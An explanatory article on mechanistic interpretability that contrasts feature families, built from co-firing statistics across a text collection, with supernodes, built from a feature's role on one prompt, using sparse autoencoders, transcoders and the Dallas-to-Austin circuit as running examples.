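# Feature families and supernodes: grouping features that fire together in a language model

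## Features, layers and token positions

Feature families and supernodes are groups of features, the small units into which researchers split the internal activity of a language model. A feature is active on few inputs and often matches a concept that a person can name, such as the state of Texas. A concept usually has more than one feature. When a model processes a sentence about Texas, several Texas features may be active together, some in the same layer and some in different layers, and anyone following the computation has to decide which to treat as one unit. Families are based on statistics over a large collection of text, while supernodes are based on the role that features play on a single prompt. Both ideas belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. The main open question is whether a given group is a working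 part of the model or only a set of features that happen to fire together.

### Inside the model

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and predicts the next one. A token's place in the sequence is its token position. The running example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a competent model completes with "Austin". Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a public tool for tracing computations in open models, shows how Google's small model Gemma 2 2B splits this prompt into tokens. With a start marker at position 0 and "Fact:" in front of the sentence, "capital" is at position 4, "Dallas" at 9 and "is" at 10. At every layer, the model holds a separate vector of numbers, called an activation vector, for each position.

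That vector starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the running sum at layer $i$ as

$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)},$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $\mathbf{m}$ the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The sum $\mathbf{r}$ is the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, and what a layer has added stays there unless a later layer actively cancels it. So if an early layer adds a direction that stands for Texas, that direction will often still be present many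 layers later.

Attention heads move information between positions. In the Dallas prompt, the model has to produce its answer at "is", but "Dallas" is one position back and "capital" is six positions back, so heads have to carry information from both positions to "is". MLP layers work within one position. An MLP expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. Each number in this list is a neuron. The MLP passes each number through a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original width.

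After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more probable. "Austin" is the model's answer because it has the highest logit at the position of "is".

### Why neurons are hard to read

Examining a language model's neurons one by one often fails to show what the model is doing, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

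The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it deliberately by training a tiny network to compress five input properties into two numbers and then recover all five. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each property was rare, the network stored extra ones by using directions that were no longer at right angles. This causes interference, because one active property also looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. But the interference does little harm, because rare properties seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can filter out a little noise. Spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions have room for a great many directions that are almost at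 right angles.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which so few neurons could be active that superposition was impossible, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose a network has one neuron, either on or off, and receives four equally common kinds of input, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on the first kind, the network predicts perfectly there and assigns equal probability to three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the network always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

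Neurons can still be useful units, so some supernodes consist of plain neurons. Arora and colleagues studied neurons inside the MLP of Llama 3.1 8B, before the projection back to the residual stream, whereas much of the earlier work had studied units after that projection. This change alone made the sets of units they needed about a hundred times smaller. With a better method for scoring each neuron's effect, around 200 neurons were enough to explain almost all of how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, which is about as compact as the best result with learned features.

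### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Most of the work on grouping starts from learned features all the same. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

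Its decoder rebuilds the vector from the few that are not zero:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the amount of that direction in $\mathbf{x}$. Training penalises both the distance between $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and $\mathbf{x}$ and the total feature activation. The second penalty makes the code sparse. The set of learned features is called a dictionary.

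Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries, with between 512 and 131,072 features, on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Other designs fix the number of active features. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studies public SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M. At each token position, these SAEs keep the 16 highest-scoring features out of 32,768 and set the rest to zero.

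To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read the passages on which it is most active, or have a language model read them and propose a label. Neuronpedia lists a feature in layer 0 of GPT-2 small labeled "references to the state of Texas" and another in layer 12 of a Gemma model labeled "locations or events related to Dallas, Texas". GPT-3.5 wrote both labels. A label is a guess from examples. Bricken and colleagues deliberately took no position on the separate question of whether the model itself is built out of features.

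Both of these are SAE features of the residual stream, as were most of those in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the first papers to apply the method to language models. An SAE of this kind can show that something about Texas is present at a position, but not which step of the computation put it there. For this reason, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use transcoders in *Circuit Tracing*. A transcoder has the same two parts as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input.

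$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{a}$$

Now $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream before the MLP, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is an estimate of the MLP's output $\mathbf{y}$, and JumpReLU keeps a number only if it exceeds a threshold. The features in $\mathbf{a}$ replace the MLP's computation. At least one nonlinear MLP lies between any two SAE features in different layers, which makes the effect of one feature on the other hard to state. Transcoder features bridge the MLP, so once attention patterns and normalisation are held fixed, the input to a later feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and later ones.

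### Co-firing, ablation and steering

Two features co-fire when both are active at the same token position, in the same layer or in different ones. In the largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model of 2024, an average of 235 features out of 30 million are active per token. A token with 235 active features has over 27,000 co-firing pairs, and most of those pairs probably have little to do with each other. A single instance of co-firing is therefore very weak evidence that two features belong together.

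*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the data. If Dallas and Texas only ever appeared in the same texts, for example, a dictionary could learn one feature for the pair and reconstruct the activations as well as it would with two.

To learn what a feature does, researchers change it and run the model again. In Li's notation, a feature has coefficient $u_i$ and direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the experimenter multiplies the coefficient by a factor $\alpha$. This adds

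$$(\alpha - 1)\,u_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

to the activation vector. With $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes. With $\alpha = 0$ the feature is gone, and that is ablation. (Arora and colleagues use a variant, mean ablation, which sets a unit to its average over a dataset instead of to zero.) Any other factor is steering. Ameisen and colleagues often choose $\alpha = -1$, which turns the feature's contribution around, because setting features to zero frequently does too little to change the output. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so that a push in the opposite direction has to make up for the part they miss. Multiplying does not help with a feature that is inactive on the prompt, since any multiple of zero is zero. In that case the experimenter sets its activation directly.

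### The Dallas prompt in two steps

A person answering the Dallas question would probably go from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas to its capital, Austin. A language model might instead go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", because the two names appeared together in so many sentences in its training data.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoder features and found both routes. In one, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" lead to "Austin". The other is a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. The best evidence for the Texas step comes from an experiment in which the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found on a parallel prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which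 it should not have done if its answer depended only on the shortcut.

Other groups have since repeated the exercise. Neuronpedia steered down the "capital" features and got the answer "Texas", as expected if the first step still happens and the second does not. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B without using a learned dictionary. The two-step account seems to describe part of what these models do on this prompt.

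### Families, chains and supernodes

The words "Texas features" in the last few paragraphs hide a choice, because there are several reasons for putting such features together.

One reason to group features is that they fire together across a whole dataset. For example, a model might have a general feature for Texas and narrower ones for its cities, its politics and its football teams. Over millions of pages, the narrow features would seldom be active without the general one, and together they would form a family. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a similar cluster of SAE features from a model of proteins, in which one feature covers a common barrel-shaped structure in general and another covers only the barrels of a particular kind of receptor. A family doesn't depend on any one prompt, and most of the Texas family might well be inactive on the Dallas prompt.

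Features can also match from layer to layer. Information persists in the residual stream, so when researchers train a separate transcoder for every layer, they may repeatedly get a new feature for the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", in which per-layer transcoders produce a path of length seven containing only Copenhagen features. The features in such a chain co-fire because each receives and passes on much the same signal. On the Dallas prompt, a chain would be a run of Texas features in successive layers. A cross-layer transcoder can collapse that run into one early feature, so the length of a chain depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

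A supernode groups features by what they do on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked an 18-layer research model to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three transcoder features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The acronym needs only the initial D, and all three features promoted the same later features, so the researchers grouped them. If the task had depended on upper and lower case, they would have had to keep the three features separate. Strictly speaking, the members of a supernode are nodes in an attribution graph, which maps the effects between active features on a single prompt. Each member is a feature at one token position.

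A single feature can belong to all of these groups. For example, a middle-layer feature for Texas might fire along with features for Houston and the state legislature across a large dataset, which puts it in a family. If the next layers have features with nearly the same direction, it is also part of a chain. If it responds to "Dallas" on the Dallas prompt and raises the score of "Austin", it also belongs in the "Texas" supernode. The groups still differ in their other members. The legislature feature may be inactive on this prompt, which would exclude it from the supernode, and the supernode may include a feature that rarely fires with the others on other prompts.

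None of these groups is yet a circuit. A circuit has edges as well as nodes: it is a part of the model's computation in which some units affect others. The "Texas" group is at most one box in the circuit for the Dallas prompt, which also needs Dallas, "capital", Austin and the effects that connect them. There are also ways to measure whether a proposed circuit does the job. Arora and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit $C$ with average values and compute

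$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where each $m$ is an average over test inputs. For the Dallas prompt, $m$ could be the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. If the researchers remove the circuit instead and keep the rest, the same ratio should fall to 0. A family or a chain contains no claim that such a test could check. A supernode comes closer, because the graph on which researchers draw it does have edges, but those edges describe a model with transcoder features in place of its MLP layers, and the original model may reach "Austin" by other steps.

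## Why several features fire for one concept

Several Texas features are active on the Dallas prompt. Ameisen and colleagues often find such sets of similar features in their graphs. They discuss several possible explanations and conclude that, whichever is right, a single feature often accounts for only part of some component of the model's mechanism. The explanation still matters for anyone grouping features. If the model spreads one step over several layers, the group is closer to a real component of the mechanism than any one feature is. But grouping only reverses a split made by the dictionary if the dictionary has divided one signal into several features, and a different dictionary would then need a different group.

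### Splitting and absorption

Sometimes a dictionary has many narrow features where a person would expect one broad feature, which is called feature splitting. To see how far this goes, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a cross-layer transcoder feature that fired on all twelve. Each feature fired on only some of the prompts, and the features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

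At least part of this splitting must come from the dictionary, because only the dictionary's size changed and the model stayed the same. The model's processing of all twelve prompts must also have something in common, because it raises the logit of the same token each time, and that logit depends on a single fixed direction at the end of the residual stream. But the split need not be arbitrary, since sentences can lead up to "during" in different ways, and Ameisen and colleagues think each narrow feature may stand for one kind of context.

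A small calculation shows why training favours narrow features. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for the word "digital" and another for capitalised words, with directions $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ of length 1 and at right angles to each other. On the word "Digital" both are active with strength 1, so the total activation is 2. A larger dictionary has room for a third feature that covers only the capitalised form:

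$$\mathbf{d}_3 = \frac{\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2 = \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{d}_3$$

This one feature reconstructs the vector just as well, with a total activation of only 1.41. The sparsity penalty is lower, although the dictionary contains no new information about the model. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use levels off for strong activations, so each strongly active feature adds roughly the same amount, and merging two features into one can cut the penalty almost in half.

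Only some of the extra features in a larger dictionary come from splitting. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* distinguishes novel features, which represent something the smaller autoencoder missed and mostly reduce the reconstruction error, from finer versions of features the smaller one already had, which mostly reduce the sparsity penalty. Using a small dictionary is therefore a poor way to avoid splitting, since it would also miss more of what the model represents.

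Training a dictionary to keep few features active can also leave gaps in a general feature. If a dictionary has a feature for U.S. cities and a separate one for New York, both should be active on "New York". But if the New York feature also includes the direction for cities, the general feature can stay off, so fewer features are active. This is called feature absorption, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. Absorption makes it harder to group features by co-firing, because the city feature stays off when the New York feature fires, even though the two belong together by meaning.

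Splitting makes features fire together only when their narrow contexts overlap. The contexts seem to overlap for the three "Digital" features that Ameisen and colleagues grouped on the acronym prompt, since one occurrence of the word activated all three. These features work as one unit on that prompt, but their number probably depends on the dictionary rather than the model.

The features that fire for one broad category may differ from prompt to prompt. A "say during" group drawn on one of the twelve prompts would have different members on some of the others, which makes it hard to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism each time. Late layers seem to be the worst affected. In entity-swap tests, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports an overlap between similar prompts of about 80–92% for early-layer features, but only about 0–50% for late-layer ones. Ameisen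 and colleagues suspect that the solution will need a hierarchical dictionary, in which general and specific features can coexist.

### Amplification across layers

Feature splitting can explain why several features in one layer fire for the same concept. The Copenhagen features in successive layers have a different explanation, which starts from the size of the residual stream.

In many models, including GPT-2 XL, the length of the activation vector grows exponentially from layer to layer (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023, *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*). A normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size before each layer reads it, so a signal that an early layer writes and no later layer repeats makes up a shrinking share of what each layer receives. Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that old information is hard to cancel but easy to outweigh,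 by making each new contribution about 4.5% larger than the last. At that rate, the last of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers would write about eight times as strongly as the first.

If this is right, a model that still uses an old signal has to keep writing it again. Ameisen and colleagues observed the same growth in their 18-layer research model, which is also the source of the Copenhagen example. On that example's analogy prompt, whose answer is "Denmark", per-layer transcoders produce a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, which a cross-layer transcoder collapses into features at layer 1. For graphs of this analogy, they report an average path length of 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder, with ten million features in each case.

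Similar features at successive layers are much better evidence that the model is repeating work when they come from per-layer transcoders than when they come from SAEs of the residual stream. An SAE of the residual stream also reconstructs what earlier layers left there, so Copenhagen features in SAEs at layers 5, 6 and 7 could all reflect information that was written only once. If per-layer transcoders are accurate, a Copenhagen feature at each of those layers means that each layer's MLP wrote something about Copenhagen.

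Ameisen and colleagues regard amplification as an extreme case of cross-layer superposition, in which several MLP layers work together on a single computational step. The step then corresponds to a group of features in a per-layer transcoder, not to any single feature. A cross-layer transcoder forms the group by itself, so researchers don't have to cluster features afterwards. It can also replace a chain of features with a single early one, which removes the risk of a missing intermediate step. If one Copenhagen feature is missing from a seven-step path, for example, a researcher can no longer follow the path back to the word "Copenhagen".

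However, the collapsed graph can hide real interactions. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features pass a signal along and also activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through the later layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this loop. If the original model also has the loop, the cross-layer transcoder gets the right answer through a different mechanism than the model uses.

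Someone who grouped the per-layer features by hand could make much the same mistake. If they put all the Copenhagen features in one box and all the Denmark features in another, each box would affect the other, and the diagram would no longer show the order of those effects. The Copenhagen box would also be hard to describe as a simple amplifier, because some of its later features partly respond to Denmark. A run of similar features is a good candidate for one unit if each feature mainly repeats what it received, but similar labels are not enough to establish that.

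### One dictionary for all layers

A signal can also stay in the stream for several layers, or change along the way. Researchers who train a separate SAE at every layer have to match features across layers afterwards. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) compare the features' directions to trace which features persist, change or first appear at each layer. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) instead use activation statistics from adjacent layers, and find that many features pass through from one layer to the next.

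Features don't need to be matched across layers if all layers share one dictionary. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on the residual stream vectors from every layer of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. They did this for several models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.2 3B, and kept 32 active features per vector in the main experiments. If the direction for Texas stayed the same from layer 4 to layer 12, the same Texas feature could fire at all of those layers. Lawson and colleagues expected that features would commonly switch on at some layer and then stay on.

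Over a sample of 10 million tokens, most features were indeed active at several layers. For a single prompt, however, many were active at only one. To measure the difference, Lawson and colleagues turned each feature's activity on each token into a distribution over layers:

$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(\mathbf{x}_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(\mathbf{x}_{t,\ell'})}$$

Here $h_j(\mathbf{x}_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of feature $j$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$. If the feature fires at only one layer, its distribution over layers has zero variance. Suppose a feature fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, equally strongly. The variance is zero for each token separately, but the two tokens together have a mean layer of 6 and a variance of 9.

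The real features behaved much like this one. With tokens pooled, the variance in the layer at which a single feature was active averaged between 54% and 88% of the total variance over all features, so features were not tied to particular layers. On a single token, a feature's variance was only about 1–10% of its pooled variance, which is far from what we would see if features switched on and stayed on. In a model with 24 layers and evenly spread activity, this would be a typical spread of roughly half a layer to two layers.

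One possible reason is that the coordinates shift from layer to layer, so the same information has a different direction in later layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this with a tuned lens, which uses learned transformations to bring each layer's vector closer to the last layer's format. A feature's activity on a single token became modestly more spread out across layers, but the overall result was the same.

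The information may last longer than the layer or two in which a feature is active, because each vector can have only 32 active features. As later layers write more strongly, an old signal can drop out of the top 32 but remain in the stream, where a later MLP may still be able to read it. Lawson and colleagues cite both changing representations and larger updates in later layers as obstacles. Their SAEs also left more of the variance unexplained in the two largest models (21% for Gemma 2 2B and 30% for Llama 3.2 3B) than in the Pythia models (around 8–11%), so the figures for the two largest are less reliable.

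An average over all features can also hide a few that persist. Strong features may well persist across layers even if most weaker ones do not. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* combines SAEs with systematic ablation and finds that a few high-magnitude features propagate causally through the model. It also traces which layers write these features and which remove them.

Neither grouping nor separating is a safe default for SAE features that share a label but fire at different layers. If the model wrote a signal once and several separately trained SAEs each learned a feature for it, there are several features only because there are several SAEs. But if the content changed between layers, for example from the name of a city to the state that contains it, the features belong to different steps, and grouping them would hide the part of the computation that researchers want to explain.

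### Concepts that vary along a curve

Some concepts vary by degree, and a model may need many features to cover them even within a single layer. The best-studied case is the length of a line of text. Books, emails and source code often have lines of limited width, so a model predicting such text has to determine from the tokens alone whether the next word will fit on the line.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied this ability in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters, then looked for features whose activity depended on the number of characters since the last line break. Their features came from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary related to the cross-layer transcoder.

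Ten features covered the whole range of character counts. For example, one covered roughly 35 to 55 characters and the next covered roughly 45 to 65. The ranges became wider as the count grew. Usually two features were active at a given count, and sometimes three. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons in an animal's brain that each fire when the animal is in a particular place.

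Several features fire for the count because the model stores it along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within that space, the counts form a long twisting curve. A single feature has a fixed direction and cannot follow a curve, but several features at intervals along it can, if neighbouring ones blend into each other. One feature would be enough if the counts lay along a straight line, since it could fire more strongly as the count rose, while the dictionary would need 150 features if each count had its own direction. Reconstructing the vectors from the ten features alone gave almost the same curve, with slight kinks where the features sit.

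The model also uses this curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the main dimensions of the curve at one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also edited the count directly on a prompt with a limit of 50 characters. The text stops 42 characters into a line and the next word, "aluminum", does not fit, so the model should start a new line. At a few early layers, the researchers took the activation vector $\mathbf{a}$, subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count $c$:

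$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{42} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_c$$

Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The ten features therefore make a good group in that together they carry one quantity the model uses. The division into ten comes from describing a curve with separate directions, but it is not arbitrary, because Gurnee and colleagues found similar features in dictionaries of different sizes. They sometimes also found further splitting, with separate features for different line widths. They call this fragmentation a "complexity tax" on the interpretation.

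Co-firing would only partly reveal this group. Features for neighbouring counts fire together, but a feature for the start of a line and one for the end of a long line would not be expected to. On any one prompt, a supernode for the count at the last token would contain only the two or three members of the group active there.

The geometric description is simpler, but so far it works best where researchers already know which quantity to look for, and it is less clear what that quantity would be for Texas. Gurnee and colleagues found similar curves for other ordered concepts. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies their line-breaking task to open models, where size alone does not determine how well a model performs.

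### Similar features with different effects

Several features with nearly the same label could come from any of these causes, or they could do different things. Anthropic published a clear example of similar features with different effects in May 2026. The prompt asks for the colour of grass in one word. Two cross-layer transcoder features in the middle layers fire on the same token. The texts that activate them most are similar, and both directly promote words for green. By these measures they look like a split pair.

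On the grass prompt, inhibiting one of two features about green changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feeds later features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The two features belong to different computations, so a "green" supernode on the grass prompt should probably contain only the one that affects the answer.

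You can see the difference in what each feature connects to. The researchers ranked the later features by connection weight, adjusted for how strongly the two connected features fire together in real text. Comparing connections is also a useful check on the other groups. The three "Digital" features on the acronym prompt promoted the same later features, which is a better reason to group them than the word they share.

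The check is far from perfect. Anthropic collected ten sets of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one changed the model's answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that most activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each feature promotes brought it to 0.355. Ten sets is a small sample, but the results suggest that similar-looking examples alone are not a good enough reason to group features.

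## Finding families from co-activation across a dataset

To find a feature family, researchers run a model on a large collection of text, record where each feature is active, and look for features active in the same places. This covers much more of a feature's behaviour than looking only at the few passages where it fires most strongly. There are several ways to measure how much two features fire together, and the choice can decide which features end up in a family.

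### Measuring co-firing

Suppose feature A stands for Texas and fires on 1,000 tokens out of a million. Feature B stands for cities in Texas and also fires on 1,000 tokens, 600 of which it shares with A. Feature D fires on 300,000 tokens, including 800 of the tokens on which A fires. Feature E stands for one small Texan town and fires on only 10 tokens, always together with A.

Let $N$ be the total number of tokens, $n_A$ the number on which A fires, and $n_{AX}$ the number on which A and some other feature X both fire. Three common measures are the Jaccard overlap, the conditional frequency and the ratio to chance:

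$$J = \frac{n_{AX}}{n_A + n_X - n_{AX}}, \qquad P(X \mid A) = \frac{n_{AX}}{n_A}, \qquad R = \frac{N\,n_{AX}}{n_A\,n_X}$$

The Jaccard overlap is the number of tokens on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one fires. The conditional frequency is the share of the tokens on which feature A fires where feature X fires too. The ratio to chance is the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number expected if they fired independently.

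| Pair | Shared tokens | Jaccard overlap | Conditional frequency, given A | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 600 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 600 |
| A and D | 800 | 0.003 | 0.80 | 2.7 |
| A and E | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

A's top partner is B by Jaccard overlap, D by conditional frequency, and E by the ratio to chance. Much of D's score comes from how often it fires, since it would share about 300 tokens with A even if the two fired independently. E shares ten tokens with A where chance predicts only 0.01, which gives an enormous ratio, but all ten could come from a single article.

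Jaccard overlap is badly suited to families with one general feature and several specific ones, even though it looks like the safest of the three here. E never fires without A, as we would expect of a narrow feature and its general counterpart, but their overlap is only 0.01 because A fires on 990 other tokens. Computing the conditional frequency in both directions helps with such pairs. A fires on all of E's tokens, while E fires on 1% of A's. By the same test, D looks like a parent of A, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether it is a very general parent or stands for something as unspecific as English prose.

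Seeing two features fire together on a single token is very weak evidence that they belong to the same family. The 235 features active on an average token in Claude 3.5 Haiku form 235 × 234 / 2 = 27,495 pairs. Even if all 235 belonged to families of five with every member active, there would be 47 families with ten pairs each, so only 470 pairs, or 1.7%, would lie within a family. Two unrelated features that each fire on 1,000 tokens in a million should share about one token by chance, so seeing A and B together once is about what we would expect if they were unrelated. Seeing them together 600 times is strong evidence of some link, although it is weaker evidence than 600 independent observations because neighbouring tokens come from the same text and share its topic.

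### General and specific features in one dictionary

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, build families from conditional frequencies. They use text embeddings, each a single vector for a whole passage, rather than activations from inside a language model as it predicts text. They embedded the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small model and trained separate SAEs for the two fields. With only one layer and no token positions, two features co-fire if they are active on the same abstract.

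The researchers first discard features whose labels do not predict well where they fire. For the remaining features, they count the abstracts $C_{ij}$ on which features $i$ and $j$ are both active and divide by how often $i$ is active:

$$C^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i + \epsilon}$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of abstracts on which $i$ fires, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result is the conditional frequency, which was 0.6 for A and B. The researchers discard values below 0.1 and use the rest as links in a graph. They then build a maximum spanning tree, which connects features by the strongest links that do not form a loop. They point each link from the feature that fires more often to the one that fires less often, so the parent is the more general feature and its children are more specific. A family is a parent together with everything below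 it in the tree. Because a tree leaves out many links, they remove the parents, build a new tree from what is left, and repeat, for three rounds in all. Finally, they drop families that nearly duplicate another.

The typical family has five to seven features. If families are real clusters, their members should fire together more often than they fire with features outside the family. O'Neill and colleagues checked this by sorting the co-occurrence matrix so that each family forms a block on the diagonal, then comparing the average inside the blocks with the average outside them. They did the same for a matrix that also accounts for how strongly the features fire.

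| Field | Active features / dictionary size | Inside vs. outside, counts | Inside vs. outside, strengths | Parent–child vs. child–child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 16 / 3,072 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 10.99 |
| Astrophysics | 32 / 6,144 | 4.72 | 5.87 | 11.75 |
| Astrophysics | 64 / 9,216 | 2.00 | 3.05 | 6.87 |
| Machine learning | 16 / 3,072 | 8.35 | 0.89 | 2.44 |
| Machine learning | 32 / 6,144 | 7.33 | 1.07 | 3.50 |
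| Machine learning | 64 / 9,216 | 1.78 | 2.57 | 1.22 |

The ratios for plain counts are weaker evidence than they look because the families came from the same counts, and any method that groups features with high counts will produce blocks with high counts. Even with this bias, the ratio falls to 2 or less in the largest dictionaries. The ratio for strengths is a partial check. It is close to 1 in the two smaller machine-learning dictionaries, so by that measure family members were about as closely linked to outsiders as to each other.

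The last column compares how often children fire with their parent and with one another. In astrophysics, they fire with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another. A Texas family would probably look similar, since features for Houston and for the state legislature would both fire with the general Texas feature but seldom together. A method that required every pair in a family to co-fire would miss most of such a family.

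This procedure handles dense features poorly. In the smallest dictionaries the average feature is active on only 0.5% of abstracts, but any feature active on more than 10% would pass the 0.1 threshold with nearly every other feature by chance. In the constructed example, D would pass it easily, and the tree would connect A to D before connecting A to B. Absorption can cause the opposite error by leaving a family without its parent.

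O'Neill and colleagues also tested families as a way to control a literature search. They changed a query's embedding by turning features up or down, then asked a language model to identify from the new search results which topic had changed. Changing a whole family worked about as well as changing one feature, but it beat rewriting the query in words only when the researchers turned the family down. They suggest that turning up a general topic does not require turning up all of its narrow subtopics. The experiment shows that families can be useful for adjusting an embedding, but it does not show that a language model computes with them.

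### Correlations between adjacent layers

A language model's features for Texas may be spread over several layers. Balcells and colleagues therefore compare features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, using residual-stream SAEs with 24,576 features per layer. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and computed four scores for every pair of features from adjacent layers, about 6 billion pairs. The first score is the Pearson correlation between the two features' activations, and the second is their Jaccard overlap. The other two are conditional frequencies, which they call sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's tokens on which the later one also fires, and necessity is the share of the later feature's tokens on which the earlier one also fires. For the last three scores, a feature counts as active only if it reaches at least 20% of its maximum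 activation.

The researchers count a feature as passing through to the next layer if some feature there has a correlation of at least 0.95 with it. One feature for the word "panic" has a close match at every layer from 0 to 5. But more than half of the features at each layer have no match in the layer before or no match in the layer after, and this share rises to 80% in the later layers. The exact shares depend on the threshold, since a feature whose best match has a correlation of 0.9 counts as new. The researchers set the threshold by reading the labels of sample pairs and judging whether they meant the same thing.

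A feature could also seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the part of the activations that this SAE fails to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. The researchers think the features may have split or merged.

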